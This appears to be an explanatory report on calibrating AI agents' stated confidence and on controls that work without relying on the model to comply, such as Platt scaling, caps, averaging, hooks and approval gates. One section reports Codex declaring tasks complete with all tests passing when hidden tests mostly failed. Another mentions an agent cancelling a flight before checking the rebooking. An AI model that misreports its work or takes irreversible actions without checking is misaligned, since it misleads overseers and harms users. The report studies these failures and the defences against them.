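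The last step is to choose a correction and test it on new cases, because a correction will nearly always look good on the cases it was fitted to. The test should compare it with both the uncorrected numbers and a single correction for all domains. The new cases should come later than the ones used for fitting, as they will in practice. For *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Dai, Teehan and colleagues fitted simple corrections to forecasts on questions settled by July 2025 and tested them on questions settled from August onwards.

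### Written notes about the model's record

A developer can add the model's results to the prompt, for example "on database tasks you stated 80% confidence and were right 60% of the time". Unlike "avoid overconfidence", this gives the model the size of the error and the kind of task where it occurs.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, tested a detailed version of this idea. A model first played a 50-round game, answering multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and stating its confidence in each answer. With four options and confidence c, the score was:

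Right answer: 30 × log₂(4c)

Wrong answer: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer gained 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, the figures were 60 and 187. A model maximizes its expected score under this rule by stating its true confidence.

The researchers made a written record of the game, listing the model's choice, confidence and score in every round, its running averages, and a label such as "overconfident". They placed this record before each new question. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20b and o3-mini on academic, general-knowledge and school mathematics questions.

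| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record of past results | 63% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The record reduced calibration error by 0.03 to 0.04, whether or not the models reasoned first. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error much more, partly because it raised accuracy closer to the high confidence that the models already stated.

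The record sometimes had far too little effect on a model's confidence. Without written reasoning, Llama got only about 12% of the mathematics questions right. Its record showed that it was overconfident, but seeing the record lowered its calibration error only from 0.83 to 0.77. For o3-mini, which was fairly well calibrated to begin with, the record cut the error from 0.101 to 0.080 but reduced AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684.

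A longer record didn't reliably help. On the academic questions, extending the record from 50 to 100 rounds raised Llama's calibration error from 0.33 to 0.38. On mathematics, ten rounds gave a lower error than 50.

Fang and colleagues also tried a scoring rule under which right answers gained as many points as wrong answers lost, and the results were nearly the same. Under this rule, a model with more than a 50% chance of being right would maximize its expected score by always stating the highest confidence allowed, although Fang and colleagues describe the rule as rewarding honesty. The similar results suggest that the models responded much more to the hits and misses in the record than to the incentive.

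The experiment used the same record, from one kind of question, for all three subjects. Fang and colleagues take the improvement across subjects as evidence that overconfidence is a stable trait of a model. A shared record works when a model is overconfident almost everywhere, but in the two-domain example, a record from A would make the model's confidence in B less accurate. Separate notes for each domain would avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't test them or compare notes with a fitted function.

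Studies of longer written memories give mixed results. *ForecastCompass* (2026) built up notes on which factors predict events and how to set probabilities, and revised these notes after questions were settled. The notes improved forecasts and calibration, and still helped in later periods and with other models. But in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a persistent memory reduced the cost of research more consistently than it improved forecasts.

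The one advantage notes have over functions is that they can describe a situation. With a note, a developer could ask the Opus agent to give a reason whenever its forecast contradicts its calculation. A function that receives only the number 25% gives the same output for the New York forecast as for a sound forecast of 25%. But a note is still an instruction, so the agent may ignore it or apply it in the wrong cases.

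### Platt scaling

With a fitted function, the agent answers as usual and software changes the number. The model doesn't have to understand or obey anything. The most common function is Platt scaling, which works on the log odds of a probability:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Corrected logit = a × logit(p) + b

The software then converts the corrected logit, x, back into a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Values of the coefficient a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, which suits a forecaster that is too cautious, and values between 0 and 1 pull them towards 50%. The constant b moves every probability up or down. Developers usually choose a and b to fit past results.

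For example, a forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the logarithm of those odds is 0.847. With a = √3 ≈ 1.73 and b = 0, the correction multiplies this logarithm by √3 to give 1.468, which converts back to a probability of about 81%. It also turns 30% into 19%, 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

Whether this correction helps depends on how often events forecast at 70% happen. The calibration penalty in the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and that frequency. Moving from 70% to 81% therefore improves the score only if the events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and worsens it if the original 70% was accurate.

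When the number is the probability that an answer is right, adjusting b alone can correct both domains in the example. With a = 1, setting b to −0.98 turns 80% into 60% in domain A, and setting it to +0.98 turns 60% into 80% in domain B.

Platt scaling with a positive coefficient never changes the order of the forecasts it adjusts, so it can't improve AUROC within one domain. The same is true of isotonic regression, except where it creates ties. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, so it can correct more irregular errors than Platt scaling, but it needs more data.

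### Gains for forecasting systems

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses Platt scaling as its final step. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge too much, turning a well-supported 85% into something like 60%. They averaged ten forecasts for each question on ForecastBench, a set of questions from prediction markets and public data, and then tried several corrections. The averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140 before correction.

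| Correction | Fixed coefficient of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed coefficient improved the score by 0.0064. To avoid tuning the system to the test, the researchers took the coefficient from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. When they fitted Platt scaling on another benchmark, a little over half of this gain remained. Isotonic regression lost nearly all its gain when fitted on that benchmark, probably because its flexible steps had captured details specific to it.

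Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Forecasts near 50% hardly change, and those near 0% or 100% have little room to improve. The correction makes any forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse, so it helps only if the agent is usually right about which outcome is more likely.

The same correction can also improve human forecasts. On this benchmark, the best coefficient was 1.72 for human superforecasters and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster, so by this measure the system's forecasts were more underconfident.

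Metaculus reports a larger gain across the bots in two of its quarterly tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The forecasting prompts described earlier rarely produced a reliable improvement of even 0.01.

Dai and colleagues found a similar improvement of 0.017, from 0.146 to 0.129, for Claude Sonnet 4 on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.034, and AUROC stayed at 0.723. Their original forecasts were overconfident, whereas those of Alur and colleagues were too cautious. The same kind of function corrected both because the researchers fitted or chose it for the forecasts they had.

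### One function with an adjustment for each domain

A developer can fit a separate function for every domain, but this wastes data if the domains have something in common. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a compromise called hierarchical Platt scaling:

Corrected logit = a × logit(p) + b + δₛ

ForecastBench's nine question sources share a and b, but each source s has its own adjustment δₛ. The fitting procedure adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared adjustments, so an adjustment stays near zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. The adjustments are meant for differences like those in Murphy's system, which tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics.

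The results were modest. Murphy measures them with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points and the hierarchical version added 1.80 when the prompt left out the market's estimate. When the prompt included it, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, there was no clear overall gain.

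Even these figures may be optimistic, because Murphy fitted the function for each forecast on all the other forecasts, which could include forecasts about the same question on a different date. That makes the test easier than one with entirely new questions.

The formula also can't correct event forecasts that are overconfident in both directions. A positive δₛ adjusts the constant, which moves every forecast in that source towards "yes". If an agent gives 90% to some events and 10% to others, and both are too extreme, the 90% forecasts need to come down and the 10% forecasts need to go up. That requires a different coefficient a for the source.

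### Corrections that made forecasts worse

A correction that worked for one system can harm another, even on the same benchmark. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient of √3 to forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search, again on ForecastBench questions. The team included researchers from the laboratory that built the AIA Forecaster. This time the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

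The reversal has at least two possible explanations. The AIA Forecaster corrected the average of ten forecasts, and averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle when the runs disagree. The starting score of 0.1517 is for single forecasts, which may not have needed pushing towards the extremes. GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than the earlier models, or may have responded differently to its prompt, which called it "a well-calibrated forecaster" and warned that scoring would penalize overconfidence. The study didn't test the model without that wording, so it doesn't show what effect the wording had.

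Averaging ten forecasts, without any correction, did improve the score, to 0.1417. Yuan and colleagues also trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for related questions, which brought the score to 0.1375. Without the reasoning, the score worsened to 0.1476, so the reasoning evidently added information beyond the probabilities.

Moving a fitted function to another platform can also make results worse. Dai and colleagues fitted corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

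| Correction | Brier score, original platforms | Calibration error, original platforms | Brier score, Kalshi | Calibration error, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Small model that reads the question | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both improved the forecasts on the original platforms but made them worse on Kalshi. One likely reason is that the functions were partly fitted to how often events on the original platforms turned out "yes", and that this rate was different on Kalshi.

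The correction in the last row worked better. It uses a language model with one billion parameters, which takes the question and the original forecast as input and produces a new probability. It can therefore adjust two forecasts of 70% differently if they answer different questions. This method required a much larger training set, of 7,824 settled questions with records of human or market forecasts.

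Correcting a model that is already well calibrated carries a similar risk. A version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained for forecasting had a calibration error of 0.046 on the original platforms, and Platt scaling raised it to 0.061.

### Moving an external threshold between question sets

The same problem affects decisions about whether to answer. Moon tested an external threshold on models' confidence. Isotonic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, converted the models' self-assessments into estimated chances of being right, and software released only the answers whose estimates were above the threshold.

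With this method, raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers, as it sometimes did when Moon's models decided for themselves. When Moon fitted the conversion on other questions from the same sets, the 12 checkpoints answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, they earned 0.092 points per question more than by always abstaining. When the models decided themselves, with the line naming "I abstain" as a reply, they earned 0.025 more than by always abstaining. At 75%, there was no clear difference between the two methods.

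Moon then fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on the other. A conversion fitted on TriviaQA let the models answer 29% of PopQA questions at the 75% threshold. They scored worse than if they had declined every question, and 0.071 points per question lower than when they made their own decisions with the extra line. A conversion fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA but did less damage. It still beat the models' own decisions at the 50% threshold and was not clearly better or worse at 75%.

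The asymmetry makes sense if the same level of self-assessment corresponds to fewer correct answers on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, than on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA conversion would then overestimate the models' chances of answering PopQA questions correctly. The software applied the threshold as written in both directions, but the probabilities it used were wrong.

### Small samples

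A correction for one domain needs results from that domain, and there may be few of them. In the Kalshi test of Claude Opus 4.5, the sports category had 83 questions, but economics had four and science and technology had one. The model answered 36% of the 11 cryptocurrency questions correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 15% to 65%. A correction fitted to those 11 results would mostly reflect chance.

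Moon's experiments suggest how many labelled questions a simple correction needs. For OLMo 3 7B at the 75% threshold, where always abstaining scores 0, the external threshold scored −0.89 without a conversion. It scored −0.04 with a conversion fitted on 100 labelled questions, +0.02 with 200 and +0.04 with 2,540. Fitting on 100 questions therefore removed most of the loss, but the result was still slightly worse than always abstaining. These figures are for one small model and one type of question.

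When a domain has little data, developers can combine its correction with the one for all domains. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this by taking a weighted average of a group's own Platt parameters and the overall ones. The group's parameters get a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of results in the group, so their weight is 17% with 10 results, 50% with 50 and 80% with 200. The study corrected probabilities from sources other than language models, but the method doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from.

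In the two-domain example, suppose domain A has only 25 results and the overall correction leaves the numbers unchanged. The weight is then one third, so the constant shrinks from −0.98 to −0.33, and a stated confidence of 80% becomes 74% instead of 60%. This change is too small if the measured gap is real, but it limits the harm if the gap is due to chance. As results accumulate, the corrected confidence moves towards 60%.

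### Choosing the domains

A useful domain is broad enough to provide enough results to measure, but narrow enough that the agent makes the same kind of error on most tasks. Domains that are too broad can hide opposite errors, as the combined total does in the two-domain example. Useful domains may not match the subject headings a developer would naturally choose.

Developers could instead base corrections on task difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The two-domain example has the same pattern, with overconfidence in the harder domain. To correct for difficulty, a developer needs a sign of it that is visible in advance, such as the number of files a software change affects.

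The source of the task may also matter. Murphy grouped questions by the website or database they came from, and the recommendation study grouped by catalogue. Software can identify both kinds of group automatically. If the agent has to classify its own tasks, the ones it misclassifies will get the wrong correction.

Developers can test any grouping by checking whether it works better than a single overall correction on later cases. If it doesn't, the single correction is safer because it has fewer numbers to get wrong.

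### Updates to the model or its tools

A correction is fitted to one version of an agent. When the provider replaces the model, the errors may shrink or reverse, but the function will still correct for the old ones. The failure of √3 with GPT-5.1 and the different results for Kimi and Gemini show how much the right correction can vary between models.

An agent's calibration can also change while its model stays the same. Liptay and colleagues gave four models short prompts and had them forecast in two ways, either from their own research or from summaries prepared in advance. The table shows the part of the Brier score due to poor calibration.

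| Model | Own research | Prepared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.003 | 0.020 |

For three of the four models, the penalty at least doubled with the prepared summaries. A developer may therefore need a new correction after changing an agent's search tool, just as they may after changing the model.

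Developers can refit a correction quickly by running the new version of the model on old tasks whose results are known. This works for software repairs with automatic tests, as long as the model hasn't seen the solutions in training. It is harder for forecasts. FutureSearch's stored web pages let an agent research a past question without seeing later news, but Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, still appeared to know about events after the questions were asked. It would therefore look more accurate on those questions than it will be on new ones, and a correction fitted to those results would leave its forecasts on new questions overconfident.

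## Which controls work without relying on the model to comply?

A control works without the model's compliance when software outside the model runs a check, limits a number or holds back an action. Such controls almost always run, but they can still miss mistakes.

Suppose the programmer with the login error adds "run the tests if unsure" to her project's instruction file, a text file that the coding agent reads at the start of each session. To follow this line, the agent has to remember it, judge that it is unsure and then run the tests. An agent that is wrongly 90% confident in its patch can skip the tests without breaking the rule. She could instead set up a hook, which is a script that other software triggers at a fixed point. The hook would run the tests each time the agent finishes, however confident the agent is.

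| Control | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests | The tests run at a fixed point | Whether they cover the error |
| Cap on probabilities | No number goes beyond the limit | Whether numbers within the limit are accurate |
| Averaging several runs | A Brier score no worse than the runs' average score | Whether the runs share a mistake |
| Separate checking agent | A second look at the work | Whether the second look is right |
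| Human approval | The action waits for a person | Whether the person spots the problem |

### Instruction files and hooks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md to the model with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly". But Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* tells developers that the file is "context, not enforced configuration" and that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance". It recommends a hook for anything that must happen at a specific point. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) adds that the model follows a written prohibition most of the time, but can fail to do so in long sessions or ambiguous situations.

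Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* says that with hooks, "certain actions always happen rather than relying on the LLM to choose". In the login example, Claude Code runs the programmer's script when the agent finishes responding. If the tests fail, the script returns a code that blocks the agent from stopping. The agent then receives the reason and continues working.

"Always" has some exceptions:

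- After a hook has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row, with no tool call in between, Claude Code lets it stop. Developers can raise this limit.
- If a hook script crashes, the action usually goes ahead, unless the developer has set failures to block it.
- A hook that runs after an action can't undo it.
- A hook that protects a file from the agent's editing tools doesn't stop the agent from changing the file with a shell command.

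### Do instruction files change what agents do?

Agents do follow instructions, but unevenly. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), all the models ran more tests when a project had an instruction file, and they generally followed its instructions well. The extra work raised costs without clearly improving the results.

The wording of a rule makes a large difference to how often agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 coding tasks, telling agents to put a marker comment in every Python function they added or changed. The table shows how often agents marked all of those functions for each wording of the rule.

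| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add or modify…" | "Never add or modify… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 77% | 64% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 49% | 36% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent had added or changed a function, so all four wordings required the same thing. The "if" version still did worse than the direct order with every model, though the differences were not statistically significant for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The condition in "run the tests if unsure" is harder to judge, because the agent has to assess its own uncertainty. A programmer who has to rely on an instruction file would probably do better with "run the tests before finishing".

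The study tried only one sentence for each style and one rather unusual rule, so compliance with a rule about testing could be much higher. *Harness-IF* (2026) found that all 12 leading models it tested were worse at following rules that went against their usual habits. Running tests is already a habit for many coding agents, and Claude Code's default instructions encourage it. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on, and the reminder to test matters most at the end.

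Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects instead of a benchmark. They wrote programs to check whether code changes by Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex followed 2,053 instructions. The agents always followed 54% of the instructions and never followed 37%. Average compliance with instructions about testing was 49%.

These figures are rough. The median instruction applied to only three code changes, and only 67 of the 94 checking programs the researchers inspected implemented the instruction correctly. The study also couldn't measure whether agents ran commands when instructed to, because running a command leaves no trace in the finished files. The testing figure therefore covers things such as which tests an agent wrote, but not whether it ran them.

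*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compares written rules with software checks. The system uses language models to turn each rule in an instruction file into a small program, which might block a forbidden command or search the code for a banned pattern. Across 300 software tasks, agents complied with 88.3% of the rules with feedback from these programs and 67.0% with only the written rules. When the feedback came from a model reflecting on the work, compliance was 50.3%, so in this setup asking a model to check itself was worse than adding no check.

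Software checks still left more than a tenth of the rules unmet. Some rules, such as one against using another component's stored data, are also hard to turn into a program, so ContextCov has a model judge them and issues only warnings. When a model writes the program, it can misinterpret the rule, as happened with many of the programs in Voria and colleagues' study.

### Required tests that miss the error

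A hook that requires tests to pass can't catch errors that those tests miss. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming projects and checked the results with hidden tests. When the projects included a one-page rules file, Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Codex's own tests had passed, so a hook that required only those tests to pass would have accepted all 11 results.

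The cause was a conflict between two rules. One required agents to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the other required them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the safeguard and wrote tests that assumed it was there, but Dhuri's hidden tests followed the task. Someone who gave priority to the safeguard might have sided with Codex. The 11 steps came from just four projects, where later steps built on earlier ones, so they don't show how often this happens. An agent's tests can still repeat its misunderstanding of the task, as they did here, and tests that someone else wrote beforehand are less likely to do so.

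Required tests also take time. Claude Code triggers the hook every time the agent finishes responding, even if it has only answered a question. If the tests take four minutes and the agent finishes ten times in a session, they add 40 minutes. A test that was already failing for an unrelated reason can delay a good repair.

### Limits on extreme probabilities

A cap replaces any probability beyond a limit with that limit. With limits of 5% and 95%, for example, software changes 99.9% to 95% and leaves 80% unchanged.

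The evidence for caps comes mainly from forecasting. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers of forecasting bots, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, 38% capped their forecasts, with rates of 47% in the top 15 and 29% in the lower half. Capping correlated with the winners' scores at 0.48, more strongly than any other practice in the survey did.

This is only a correlation. Developers who cap forecasts may also be more careful in other ways, such as checking for bugs. The survey covered many practices, so the one with the highest correlation probably looks better than it is.

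Caps could plausibly help, though, because Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a bot gave to what happened. If a bot gives 99.9% to the wrong outcome, its loss is −ln(0.001) = 6.9, but a 95% cap reduces that to −ln(0.05) = 3.0. When the bot is right, the cap raises its loss from 0.001 to 0.05. So the cap improves the bot's average score if its 99.9% forecasts are wrong more than about 1.3% of the time. A bot that misreads questions or relies on old news could easily be wrong that often, but the cap worsens the average score of a bot whose 99.9% forecasts are right 99.9% of the time.

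A cap doesn't correct a wrong forecast of 90%. It also removes the difference between 96% and 99.9%, so another part of the system that releases only answers above 97% will never release any.

### Averaging several runs

Averaging forecasts across runs is the only control here with a mathematical guarantee about accuracy. For any question, the Brier score of the average forecast is lower than the runs' average Brier score by exactly the variance of the forecasts.

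Suppose one run gives an event 90% and another gives it 50%, for an average of 70%. If the event happens, the two runs score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the 70% forecast scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the runs average 0.53 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts.

Combining several forecasts can improve accuracy only slightly. In Alur and colleagues' tests of the AIA Forecaster, averaging ten forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140, and taking the median lowered it to 0.1138. On a harder set of questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs, so a developer can get much of it with half as many runs.

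Averaging across runs doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, because there is no variance to reduce. It also works only on numbers, so a developer can average ten estimates of the probability that a patch works, but not ten patches.

### A separate checking agent

Alur and colleagues also tried giving the ten forecasts to another agent, a supervisor, in three different ways.

| Method | Brier score |
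|---|---|
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a new forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches, and software uses only its high-confidence revisions | 0.1125 |

The first two supervisors did worse than the simple average. The researchers read the supervisors' reasoning and concluded that language models give too much weight to unusual opinions.

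The third supervisor had a narrower job. It looked for disagreements among the ten forecasts, such as different figures for how often similar events happen, and searched for information to settle them. It then gave a revised forecast and rated its confidence that the revision was an improvement as high, medium or low. The system replaced the average with the revision only if the rating was high.

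This rule limits the damage a doubtful revision can do, because the system falls back on a method that already works. But it depends on the supervisor's stated confidence, so a supervisor that reported high confidence in every revision would replace the average every time. The improvement of 0.0015 is small, about a quarter of what Platt scaling with a fixed coefficient achieved on the same forecasts. The third supervisor differed from the others in both its searching and its confidence rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

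Coding agents can have separate checkers too. In Claude Code, a hook can prompt a model to judge whether all the requested tasks are complete, or start a second agent that runs the tests and inspects the results. Anthropic notes that these hooks always trigger, but their verdicts depend on the model's judgement. A checker that runs the tests has new evidence, whereas one that only rereads the work may be as overconfident as the reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. When an ordinary script can run the tests and read the result, a second agent adds cost and another possible source of error.

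### Matching stated confidence to an internal estimate

A method from March 2026 changes the model's stated confidence from the inside. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, combined activation steering, which Kumaran and colleagues had used to change how often a model abstained, with a way of choosing how far to steer on each question. The method has four steps:

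1. Fit a probe, a simple function that predicts how often the model will get a question right. Its input is the model's internal state just before it answers.
2. Ask about the same questions with 11 prompts that push stated confidence up or down. The average difference between the internal states behind high and low confidence gives the steering pattern.
3. Measure the average stated confidence that each strength of the pattern produces.
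4. For a new question, take the probe's estimate as the target and apply the pattern at the strength that should produce it.

For example, if the probe predicts 40% on a question where the model would normally state 90%, software subtracts enough of the pattern to lower the stated number to about 40%. The model doesn't have to follow any instruction for its stated confidence to be well calibrated.

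The table shows calibration error on mathematics problems. The middle column is for SteerConf, the method that combines cautious and confident framings.

| Model | Ordinary stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered to the internal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement over ordinary stated confidence as four- to sevenfold, but their own figures give about 4 times for Llama, 11 for Mistral and 3 for Qwen. These are all small models, and the researchers tested the full method only on mathematics.

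The method reads and changes numbers inside the model while the model runs, so only the provider, or someone running an open model, can use it. A developer who uses a model through a provider's interface receives text, and sometimes word probabilities, but not those internal numbers. Each new model also needs its own probe and pattern.

Steering also takes a lot of computation. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence separately from the answer, because they found that asking for both at once made the confidence less reliable, and they averaged 50 confidence replies per question. All the information about accuracy comes from the probe, so a developer who only needs a number could use the probe's estimate without steering the model.

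### Gates that use a poor confidence score

Developers often use software that releases results or holds them for review based on a confidence score. The software applies its threshold exactly, but that doesn't help much if the score is uninformative. The table uses the agents from the earlier example, each of which succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks.

| Agent's confidence | Gate releases results above | Failures released | Successes held back |
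|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 85% | 40 | 0 |
| 90% on every task | 95% | 0 | 60 |
| 80% on 50 easier tasks, 40% on 50 harder ones | 75% | 10 | 20 |

No threshold is useful for the first agent, because the gate releases either everything or nothing. The second agent's gate stops 30 of the 40 failures but also holds back 20 good results. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a failure is compared with a delay. Even a score that works on one set of questions can be unreliable on another, as Moon found when moving an external threshold between two sets.

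### Human approval for costly actions

A gate can instead depend on what the agent is about to do. The developer lists high-stakes actions, such as deleting data or sending a payment, and the software requires a person's approval before each one, however confident the agent is. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call can return "ask", which shows the user a permission prompt, or "deny", which cancels the call. If nobody is there, the hook can save the call for a later decision.

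Asking is worthwhile when:

(chance that the action is wrong) × (chance that the person notices) × (cost of the mistake) > cost of asking

Suppose 2% of an agent's deletions are wrong, a person would notice 80% of those, and each mistake costs $5,000. Having a person review each deletion first then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80 per deletion, well above the $5 cost of a review. At the same rates, reviewing a formatting change that costs $10 to reverse saves only 16 cents. The calculation uses the agent's past error rate, so the agent doesn't have to identify which deletions are wrong.

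Asking a person to approve every action would cause long delays, and people who see dozens of prompts a day may start approving them without reading them. Automatic approval, on the other hand, can allow too much. Anthropic warns that a hook with too broad a filter could approve every request, including file changes and shell commands.

The person also needs the right information. In the case described earlier, where an agent cancelled a flight before finding a problem with the new booking, the user would probably have approved a prompt that asked only "Cancel this flight?", because they had asked for the cancellation. To prevent the mistake, the software would also have to require the agent to check the new flight first and show the result in the prompt.
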